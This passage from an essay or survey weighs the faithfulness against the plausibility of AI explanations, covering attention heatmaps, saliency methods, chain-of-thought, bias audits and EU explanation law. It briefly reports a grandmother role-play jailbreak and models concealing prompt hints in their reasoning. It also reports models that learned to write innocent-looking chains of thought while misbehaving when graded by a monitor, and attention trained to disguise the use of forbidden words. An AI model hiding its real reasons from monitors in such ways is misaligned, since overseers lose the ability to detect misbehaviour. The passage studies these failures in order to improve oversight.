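$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The score was 0.84 for film reviews and 0.82 for short questions. Since the annotators approved of about half of the mixed film-review heatmaps, a kappa of 0.84 means that they agreed on roughly 92% of them. That is high, but half the heatmaps had shuffled weights, and it isn't hard to agree that "the", "of" and a comma are irrelevant. Bibal and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that the words with the most attention can form a plausible explanation. The better evidence for that is the 84%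 and 98.5% approval.

The film-review figures also slightly resemble Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system. With the original weights, the model was right about 95% of the time when annotators approved of the heatmap and about 72% of the time when they did not. Someone who trusted the model less when the heatmap looked odd would have caught some errors, even though the weights had little effect on the output. With only nine errors per 100 reviews, this evidence is suggestive at best.

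In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) changed the training of an LSTM so that its hidden states would differ more from one another, which should tie each state more closely to its own word. They showed 15 computer science graduates heatmaps from the ordinary and the modified model for 200 texts from each of four datasets. For each text, three of the graduates chose the better heatmap overall, the one that highlighted all the words necessary for the prediction, and the one that left out unnecessary words, and the majority decided. The modified model won on every dataset and every criterion.

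However, the annotators had no way of knowing which words were necessary for either model's prediction. They could only say which words they themselves would have needed. Their answers are therefore about the readers, although the criteria sound like questions about the model.

Even so, the modification seems to have improved faithfulness as well as plausibility. Bibal and colleagues report that the ordinary LSTM gave a lot of attention to punctuation on several datasets, and that its outputs barely changed when its attention weights were shuffled. They report that the modified model did better on both counts. It makes sense that both improved, because a comma whose hidden state carries less information from its neighbors is also less likely to attract attention.

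A third approach compares attention with a record of what people attend to. Bibal and colleagues describe a study by Sen and colleagues in which participants highlighted the words they thought important for classifying a text. The participants agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, which limits how closely any model could match them. Attention on top of a bidirectional encoder matched their choices fairly well, especially on words they agreed on.

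Sood and colleagues used eye tracking instead. They found that the words people and models attended to were more similar on easier questions. Among LSTMs and convolutional networks (an older design that reads a text in short overlapping stretches), models whose attention differed more from people's tended to perform worse, but this was not true of XLNet, a transformer. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) applies a similar approach to sentiment classification, using the number and length of a reader's glances at a word to measure its importance. This measure is only approximate, because readers also linger on long or unfamiliar words.

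These comparisons can show that a model attends to the same words as people. But the overlap is the same whether the model gives most of its attention to "superb" for the reason a person would or because its encoder has stored information about the whole sentence there.

### Training attention to look right

If people prefer heatmaps that match their own choices, models can be trained to produce them. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) does this for models that compare two sentences. The ordinary model often attended to full stops and words like "the". After training on words that people had highlighted, 46% of which were nouns, the model attended more to nouns, verbs and adjectives. In one pair, for example, it picked out "grin" in the first sentence and "happy" in the second.

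Bibal and colleagues are enthusiastic about training attention on human rationales, which they describe as a way to improve both performance and explanations. They cite work by Strout and colleagues in which this training produced explanations that users accepted more readily and sometimes also improved the model's performance.

Better performance is a benefit, but it's less clear that the explanations improve. In the rival models of 2019, training moved attention away from the informative words with almost no change in the output. Presumably training can also move attention onto the words people like while the rest of the network works much as before. The new heatmap might then be more convincing but no more faithful. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that attention maps can indeed mislead people about whether a model is biased.

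Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of how training a model to imitate human explanations could hide a bad reason. A reviewer writes that a film about the history of Iran was interesting but that they were disappointed it was so short. The model calls the review negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and it would call the same review positive if the film were about Hawaii. Human annotators would avoid marking "Iran" as a reason, so a model trained to imitate their highlights learns to highlight "disappointed" instead. Anyone who saw this would think the model had made an innocent mistake about one word.

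Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue". People give explanations to teach, for example, or to check that they have understood something, to assign blame, or to justify themselves. Of these, only justification aims to persuade, and it serves the person explaining. Someone who receives an explanation from a model wants to understand the decision and gains nothing from being persuaded of it, least of all when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg compare a convincing explanation of a wrong decision to a lie. The comparison has some force even if the model intends nothing, because its developers chose to reward it for looking reasonable.

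The criticism applies to rewarding explanations for content that people like to see. It applies much less to making explanations clearer, because using shorter words in a faithful explanation, or drawing it so that people read it correctly, does not change its content.

### Do heatmaps help people judge a model?

Some studies ask people whether they like a heatmap. Others test whether people who have seen some heatmaps can tell when the model will be right. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran the second kind of test with 180 people who had no background in the field. The title is misleading, because they studied a classifier of bird photographs and used "attention" for any method that shades the important parts of an image. None of their five methods displays attention weights. They chose to work with images because they believed that shading in images reflects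 what matters to the classifier, and they wanted to test whether faithful heatmaps help people.

They divided the participants into nine groups. Five saw heatmaps, each made by a different method. Three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how much a concept like "stripes" contributed to an output, or what change to the image would have changed the output. The last group saw only the classifier's outputs. The researchers measured two kinds of justified trust. Positive trust was the share of correctly classified images that a participant expected the classifier to get right, and negative trust was the share of misclassified images that the participant expected it to get wrong.

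The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on either measure, while people who saw the concepts or the alternative images did significantly better. In another experiment, participants rated the reliability of three classifiers of different quality, and heatmaps again helped no more than having no explanation. These results fit those of Shitole and colleagues, whose student participants did barely better than guessing after seeing a heatmap.

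The main experiment had about 20 people per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and it doesn't show that heatmaps over text would fail too. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heatmaps' usefulness between 1.5 and 2.1 and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. Their dissatisfaction with the heatmaps was apparently justified, so approval can track usefulness. But they were judging whether the explanations had helped them, which they were in a position to know, and not whether the explanations described the classifier accurately.

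### Faithful first, then plausible

A middle position is that plausibility matters only once an explanation is known to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg come close to it when they say that people who understand the steps a model took can decide for themselves whether those steps make sense. Plausibility is then a test of the model's reasons rather than of the explanation.

An example from Agarwal and colleagues shows why the order matters. A language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its stated reasons are the white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The physician finds these reasons sensible and accepts the prediction, but the model actually relied on the day of the week of the appointment. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the day, and the physician would have found it implausible and rejected the prediction.

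The same point can be put as arithmetic. Let $G$ mean that a model relies on good reasons, $B$ that it relies on bad ones, and $L$ that its explanation looks good to an expert. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G \mid L)}{P(B \mid L)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(L \mid G)}{P(L \mid B)}.$$

Suppose that 80% of models rely on good reasons, so the odds are 4 to 1 before anyone sees an explanation. A fairly faithful method gives good-looking explanations for 90% of the models with good reasons and 10% of those with bad ones. A good-looking explanation then raises the odds to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%, and a bad-looking one lowers the probability to about 31%. Now suppose that developers have trained the method to please people, and it gives good-looking explanations for 95% of models of either kind. The ratio of these two rates is 1, so the probability stays at 80% whatever the expert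 thinks of the explanation.

So the method doesn't have to be perfectly faithful, but its explanations have to look less convincing when the model's reasons are worse. Training the method to produce convincing explanations removes this difference. Developers can also remove it without training, by trying several methods and keeping the one whose heatmaps look best.

Experts can also be wrong about what counts as a good reason. If a model has found a real pattern that doctors don't yet know about, a faithful description of it will seem implausible to them. An implausible heatmap would have correctly signaled a problem with the network that classified handwritten digits using a gray square in the corner, but if a model relies on an unfamiliar blood marker, there might be no problem. An implausible but faithful explanation is therefore a reason to investigate the model, but not enough by itself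 to reject it.

The middle position is consistent with an apparent counterexample from teaching. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a student who asks a language model for the value of 5!. The faithful explanation may be that the model memorized the answer, but the student is better served by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. This calculation explains why 5! is 120, not why the model said so, which the student didn't ask. Its faithfulness to the model only becomes an issue if someone presents it as a description of how the model works.

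### Language models that explain themselves

A large language model can explain its own answer in fluent prose, which is more convincing than a heatmap. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues argued that such explanations are plausible "by default". Developers first train the models on text written by people, so the models' explanations resemble human ones. They then train the models further on people's ratings of responses, and raters reward answers that sound coherent, whether or not those answers describe what happened inside the model.

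One example from Agarwal and colleagues involves GPT-3.5, an outdated OpenAI model. It refused to explain how to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. When the user asked it to play a late grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory, it complied, although the new request contained the same two words. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model hadn't based its refusal on the chemical. That doesn't quite follow, since a word can contribute to a refusal without being enough to cause one in every context.

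A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence. People read a model's explanation of one answer and used it to guess how the model would answer related questions. Their guesses were often wrong, so the explanations had given them an inaccurate picture of the model.

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) report the more hopeful result that models with more plausible explanations also have more faithful ones. They tested six versions of Google's Gemma 2. To measure faithfulness, they copied internal values from a run on the original question into a run on an altered one, and recorded which values did most to restore the original output. They did this for the answer and for the explanation, then compared the two patterns. On a task of recognizing statements that defy common sense, the faithfulness score rose from −0.06 for the smallest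 base model to 0.51 for the largest chat model, and plausibility tended to rise with it.

This is weak evidence. Six models are very few, as Yeo and colleagues say. The same two models were right 52% and 95% of the time, so greater general ability could explain both trends. A correlation across models also doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is likely to be the more faithful one, which is what a user would want to know.

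No people rated the explanations either. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored them on six statements, including that the explanation is easy to understand, that it is satisfying, and that it accurately reflects the model's decision-making. These statements mix understandability and persuasiveness with faithfulness, which GPT-4o couldn't judge from the text alone.

More recent studies suggest that persuasiveness is a problem when the model is wrong. In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues cited two studies from that year in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. One of them, by Fan and colleagues, suggests that such explanations can make people worse at noticing errors. Ajwani and colleagues had earlier called this "adversarial helpfulness". It is the reverse of Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example, where explanations looked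 bad when the answers were wrong and so could warn people of errors. People lose that warning if explanations look equally good whether the answer is right or wrong.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticize how researchers measure plausibility. Most studies ignore the raters' expertise, and many compare an explanation with a single human one, as if there were only one right way to explain a decision. They recommend collecting experts' and laypeople's judgments separately and, for subjective tasks, accepting several valid explanations. These changes would measure plausibility better, but they still wouldn't measure faithfulness.

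Their main proposal is to judge explanations by *actionability*, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. A language model could restate a technical but faithful explanation in plain language for a layperson. It could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Or several models could argue for different views, so a group considers more possibilities before deciding.

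It isn't entirely clear how faithfulness fits into this. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that actionability complements faithfulness without replacing it. But they also recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, rather than as accounts of how the model reached its answer. An argument doesn't need to be faithful. If the explanation is that a patient's potassium is dangerously high, the doctor can check the blood test, whether or not the potassium level influenced the model.

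Perhaps both statements are right, but for different uses of an explanation. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to fix the model, contest its decision or predict what it will do next. Someone who wants to know whether the answer is correct needs only the argument, if they can check it. The studies of persuasive wrong answers suggest that people often can't or don't check the argument.

Herrewijnen and colleagues have not tested their proposal, but they suggest that researchers could do so by comparing people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without the explanations, and by checking whether people know when to override the model. These are sensible measures, but Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system would do very well on them. It would do badly if the researchers also asked people to reverse a wrong decision by changing the words the explanation cites, because changing a few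 random commas would rarely work.

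## Which kind of explanation does each practical use need?

A developer repairing a model and a defendant appealing against its output both want to know why it gave that output, but they will use the answer differently. Agarwal and colleagues argued in 2024 that the choice between faithfulness and plausibility depends on the use. How much uniqueness, necessity and sufficiency matter also depends on the use.

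### Debugging a model

Developers need faithfulness most, because they want to find what the model is doing wrong. Plausibility matters little to them, since an explanation that looks absurd may be the first sign of a bug.

Bastings and Filippova argue that there is no reason to use attention to tell a developer which input words mattered most, because what they call *input saliency methods* exist for this purpose. These methods usually account for the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed the words. They find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Convenience is also little reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network.

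They describe three families of methods. Occlusion methods work much like leave-one-out. Propagation methods start from the output and divide it among the inputs of each layer in turn until they reach the words. Gradient methods include the plain gradient, which measures only how sensitive the output is to an input. If the output is 5 times an input whose value is 0, the gradient is 5, but the input contributes nothing to the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the correct contribution of 0.

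Gradients also fail when the output has leveled off. Suppose a score is $\min(1, G + S)$, where $G$ and $S$ are 1 if "great" and "superb" are present and 0 if they are absent. With both present, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are 0. The method of *integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline $b$, such as an empty text, to the actual input $x$:

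$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right).$$

Along this path each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each word gets 0.5. But each word also gets 0.5 when the score is $\max(0, G + S - 1)$, which requires both words. A developer therefore can't use integrated gradients or Shapley values to tell whether the score requires both words or either one is enough.

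The evidence for preferring these methods is good but not one-sided. On the four ERASER datasets, words with large gradients were more necessary to the model's prediction than words with high attention, but on three of them they were slightly less sufficient for it. In translation, where attention matters much more than in text classification, Bastings and Filippova cite a study by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods matched words to their translations better than attention did.

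Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular method, and they admit that some are unreliable. They also say that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense, because it can't show how words combine. Their argument doesn't apply to developers who want to know what an attention head does, since attention weights are the obvious data for that purpose. For everyone else, the scores are best treated as guesses to check by editing the text and running the model again. The explanation need not be unique, but a developer fixing an error should look for other causes, because an error with two sufficient causes will remain if only one is removed.

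### Auditing for bias

Suppose a bail model recommends detention if a defendant's file shows a missed court date or contains the word "black". It recommends detaining 100 Black defendants, 60 of whom have missed a court date. For those 60, the missed date is a true and sufficient explanation. Deleting the word "black" from their files doesn't change the recommendation, so a test of necessity would not reveal the bias either. The bias appears only in the other 40 files, where deleting the word reverses the recommendation.

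One innocent explanation doesn't clear a model, even if it is faithful, because the output may also have a discriminatory reason. An auditor has to rule that out, and this is where Jain and Wallace's demand for exclusivity makes most sense. Showing that a model is biased is easier, since it takes only one file in which the word decides the outcome. Auditors should therefore test necessity on many files, including some in which the innocent reasons are absent.

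Attention weights are unsuitable for showing that a model ignores words it should not use, because developers can train the model to hide that use. Bastings and Filippova describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues that reduces the attention on a set of "impermissible" words while the model demonstrably still uses them. An auditor who received only the attention heatmaps would not detect this.

Auditors can also compare a model's outputs across groups without explaining any of them. The comparison can reveal a disparity, but finding its cause takes an explanation. Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes this easier. EU law already let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The regulation extends this permission to organizations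 that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licenses.

### Helping a person decide

A doctor or lawyer who uses a model's advice needs to notice when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example showed that even a false explanation can help if it looks less plausible when the output is wrong. They add that *any* correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve people's performance. So making every explanation more persuasive could make the advice less useful.

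People seem to trust explanations too much when they are written in fluent prose. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Si and colleagues warned that people may rely too much on a language model's written reasoning even when it is incorrect. The 2026 studies that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite suggest the same. They connect this to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. Expertise may not be enough to prevent it. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too much.

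Researchers sometimes assume that users will catch a model's errors by reading its explanations. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, built two systems that predict which laws apply to a court case. They expected users to discard wrong predictions easily because the explanations wouldn't make sense. In one system, a language model wrote the explanations, and evaluators rated them from 0 to 2. The average ratings were high (1.71 to 1.95), but the evaluators, all co-authors, rated only explanations of correct predictions, so the scores don't show that anyone would notice a wrong prediction.

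A correct prediction can also come with a bad explanation, so a lawyer who discarded every badly explained prediction could lose correct ones. In one of the examples, the model correctly predicted that a law on jointly committed crimes applied to an assault, but its explanation named four of the victim's relatives as the attackers.

People deciding whether to accept a particular answer mainly need an argument they can check, with reasons that would be enough to support the answer if true. It doesn't have to be the only possible argument, or the one the model used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it from textbook knowledge. The doctor can check the justification, so it helps with this patient. But it leaves out the copying, which may go wrong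 with the next patient, so the doctor shouldn't use it to decide how far to trust the model in future.

There is little evidence that attention weights help people catch errors. Bastings and Filippova cite a study by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task faster with attention trained on human explanations than with ordinary or random attention. Finishing faster is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that people caught more errors. The human studies of heatmaps over images were mostly discouraging.

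### Contesting or changing a decision

In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and a judge mistakes a plausible explanation of the prediction for the model's reasoning. Suppose the explanation cites two earlier arrests, but the model relied on the defendant's address. The defense might prove that one arrest was a clerical error, but the prediction would stay the same, and the defense wouldn't know to challenge the use of the address. The court needs a faithful explanation because the explanation determines what the two sides argue about.

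People who want a different decision also need to know what would change it. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 60 points. Two applicants have each lost 10 points for an unpaid bill, 9 for a recent move and 4 for using much of their available credit. One scores 52 and the other, who has a lower income, scores 45.

| What changes | Applicant with 52 | Applicant with 45 |
|---|---|---|
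| Unpaid bill | 62, accepted | 55, refused |
| Recent move | 61, accepted | 54, refused |
| Credit use | 56, refused | 49, refused |
| Unpaid bill and recent move | 71, accepted | 64, accepted |

The first applicant's refusal depended on both the bill and the move, so an explanation that names either one is correct and enough to act on, but neither is unique. The second applicant's refusal didn't depend on any one of the three items. It would be truthful to tell this applicant only about the bill, but the applicant could pay it and be refused again. A useful explanation has to name a set of changes that together would reverse the decision.

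Contesting a decision takes more than this. If the unpaid bill belongs to somebody else, the second applicant needs to know that the lender counted it, even though correcting it wouldn't be enough to change the decision.

European law now requires something close to this. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this finding asked the EU's highest court what the company must tell her.

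The answer came in February 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, sets out several points that correspond to the requirements in the attention dispute:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. This requires faithfulness and rules out a merely plausible story.
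- It could be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is counterfactual dependence, though the Court suggests it without insisting on it.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still fail.

The Court doesn't ask for a unique explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must still show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

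Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives a further right to people significantly affected by a decision that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organizations that use AI, adds that the right applies even when a person made the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rule covers only fully automated decisions.

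The "role" of the system depends partly on whether its output was necessary, meaning whether the official would have decided differently without it. Examining the model alone can't answer that. "Main elements" is vaguer. It clearly means less than a full account, but it could mean the sufficient reasons, the necessary reasons or just the largest ones. A list of the largest could omit the one fact whose correction would have changed the result, as in Shanklin and colleagues' credit example.

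It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. Article 86 is not one of them, but the rules that classify these systems as high-risk are, and they apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore seems to be in force before the category of systems it covers has any legal effect.

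An attention heatmap wouldn't meet either standard by itself. It shows how much weight one step of the model gave to each part of a text, but not how the data affected the output or what change would have altered it.

### Finding passages for a reader to check

Attention does better when the goal is to point a reader to the right part of a long document. Pawar and colleagues' other system predicts laws using attention over the sentences of a case description. It has three attention heads for each law and shows the sentence each head weights most, so the reader sees at most three sentences per law. For the European ban on torture and degrading treatment, for example, it showed a sentence in which an officer twisted a woman's arms behind her back and handcuffed her.

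The system encodes each sentence separately, so a weight on a sentence applies to that sentence and not to a mixture of its neighbors. This avoids one of the main problems raised in 2019.

Pawar and colleagues repeat Wiegreffe and Pinter's defense that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", but also test it. They removed the highlighted sentences and counted how often the system stopped predicting the law. Then they kept only those sentences and counted how often it still predicted the law.

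| Cases | Predictions tested | Lost without the highlighted sentences | Kept with only those sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts (100 laws) | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights (10 articles) | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

The predictions in the European cases look heavily overdetermined, since the highlighted sentences were usually enough for the prediction but seldom necessary. This is probably because, as Pawar and colleagues suggest, the descriptions are long and repetitive. That would be a serious fault in an explanation meant for contesting a decision, but it hardly matters to someone who wants a passage to read, because a good passage is still useful when the document contains others like it. The Indian result is more impressive than it looks, because the descriptions average about 57 sentences and removing at most three changed 43% of the predictions.

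Pawar and colleagues give no figures for randomly chosen sentences, so it is hard to say how much of the 90.2% is due to attention. More importantly, the test shows only that the sentences are sufficient for the *model*. The table covers all the system's predictions for the Indian cases, and only 45% of those were correct, so the reader still has to judge whether a sentence supports the conclusion in law.

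A sentence can also be sufficient for the model's prediction without being useful to the reader. Pawar and colleagues noticed that many case descriptions named the laws the system was supposed to predict, so they masked every number in the texts. Without the masking, the sentence with the most attention might well have been one saying that the police had registered an offense under Section 498A, which would not help a lawyer understand why that section applies.

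Using attention to trace a large language model's answer to its sources is riskier, because information can reach the answer through other tokens. Removing a source and asking again is a better test of whether the model used it, but that isn't conclusive either. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may ignore the text it has been given and answer from memory. This is not a problem for a reader who only wants to check the answer, because a passage can support the answer whether or not the model used it.

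### Judging a language model by its written reasoning

Many researchers now treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on the technique from April 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model classify them from excerpts. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. This was the case for 14 of the 35 papers on medicine and 14 of the 37 on autonomous robots.

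Barez and colleagues think this trust is misplaced unless someone has verified the chain. They propose four conditions for a faithful one:

- *Causal relevance*: each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer comes from the written reasoning and not from something else, such as a hint in the prompt.
- *Completeness*: the chain discloses every critical cause, though not every calculation.
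- *Soundness*: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

They call these conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required because a model can reason badly. They are right that it isn't required, since a chain that accurately records a mistake is faithful. Causal relevance, like other tests of strict necessity, can reject a step that correctly describes the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". They suggest that models reach such answers by several routes at once. If so, the deleted step may correctly describe one of them.

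Their best evidence comes from prompts that contain hints. In one case, the prompt for a trigonometry problem hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

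In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of this argument. They say that a chain that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text must omit most of what happens in a network. They gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option the model had not first chosen. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains did not mention it. But many of the same chains passed other tests. For one model, at least half of the chains that could be tested contained a step whose removal from the model's memory changed the answer.

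A chain can pass either of the other two tests and still leave out the hint's influence, so their disagreement with the hint test doesn't show that the hint test is at fault. One of them passes a chain if replacing it with three dots changes the answer, and the other passes it if a single step matters.

They also sampled many chains for each question. If $c$ of $n$ chains mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen chains does so is

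$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With the professor's hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would also reach about 0.9, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$, and a user normally reads only one chain. Extra samples also made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

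Their most interesting finding is that a hint can influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. The chain can therefore help produce the answer, but that doesn't make it a good explanation for every purpose. A juror who has taken a bribe may win over the others with arguments about the evidence. Those arguments helped cause the verdict, but a report that contained only them would omit the bribe, which is what an inquiry most needs to know about.

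Zaman and Srivastava are right that a chain of thought that omits a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful, but a convincing chain still isn't enough to trust a model, as Barez and colleagues argue. A user can treat the chain as an argument when checking an answer, but is in the same position as a bias auditor when looking for a hidden motive. A chain that reveals a plan to cheat is valuable evidence, but the absence of such a plan doesn't show that the model has no hidden motive. Barez and colleagues accept that chains are useful for this kind of monitoring, especially on hard tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps. They also cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which researchers made the monitoring part of the training reward, and models learned to write innocent-looking chains while still misbehaving.

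Attention weights can't settle whether the model used a written step. Changing the step and letting the model continue is a better test.

The table shows what each use requires of an explanation. "E" marks entries that rest at least partly on experiments, and "A" marks those that rest on argument alone, including interpretations of the law.

| Use | Uniqueness | Necessity | Sufficiency | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Can attention weights serve? |
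|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | No (A) | Useful for finding a fix (A) | Useful for finding backup causes (A) | Yes (A) | No (A) | Usually second best (E) |
| Auditing for bias | Yes, to clear a model (A) | Yes, tested across many cases (A) | One innocent reason is not enough (A) | Yes (A) | No, it can mislead (E) | No, training can disguise them (E) |
| Helping a person decide | No (A) | No (A) | Yes, as an argument to check (A) | Only for judging the model itself (A) | Only if wrong outputs look worse (E) | Little sign that they help catch errors (E) |
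| Contesting or changing a decision | No (A) | Yes, of single facts or sets of facts (A) | The proposed changes must be enough (A) | Yes (A) | It must be understandable (A) | Not by themselves (A) |
| Finding passages to check | No (A) | No (A) | Yes, as judged by the reader (A) | No (A) | It must be easy to check (A) | Yes, for some models (E) |
| Judging a model by its written reasoning | Yes, to rule out hidden reasons (A) | Useful, but backups can hide it (E) | Not enough to rule out hidden reasons (A) | Yes (A) | No, it can mislead (E) | Not by themselves (A) |
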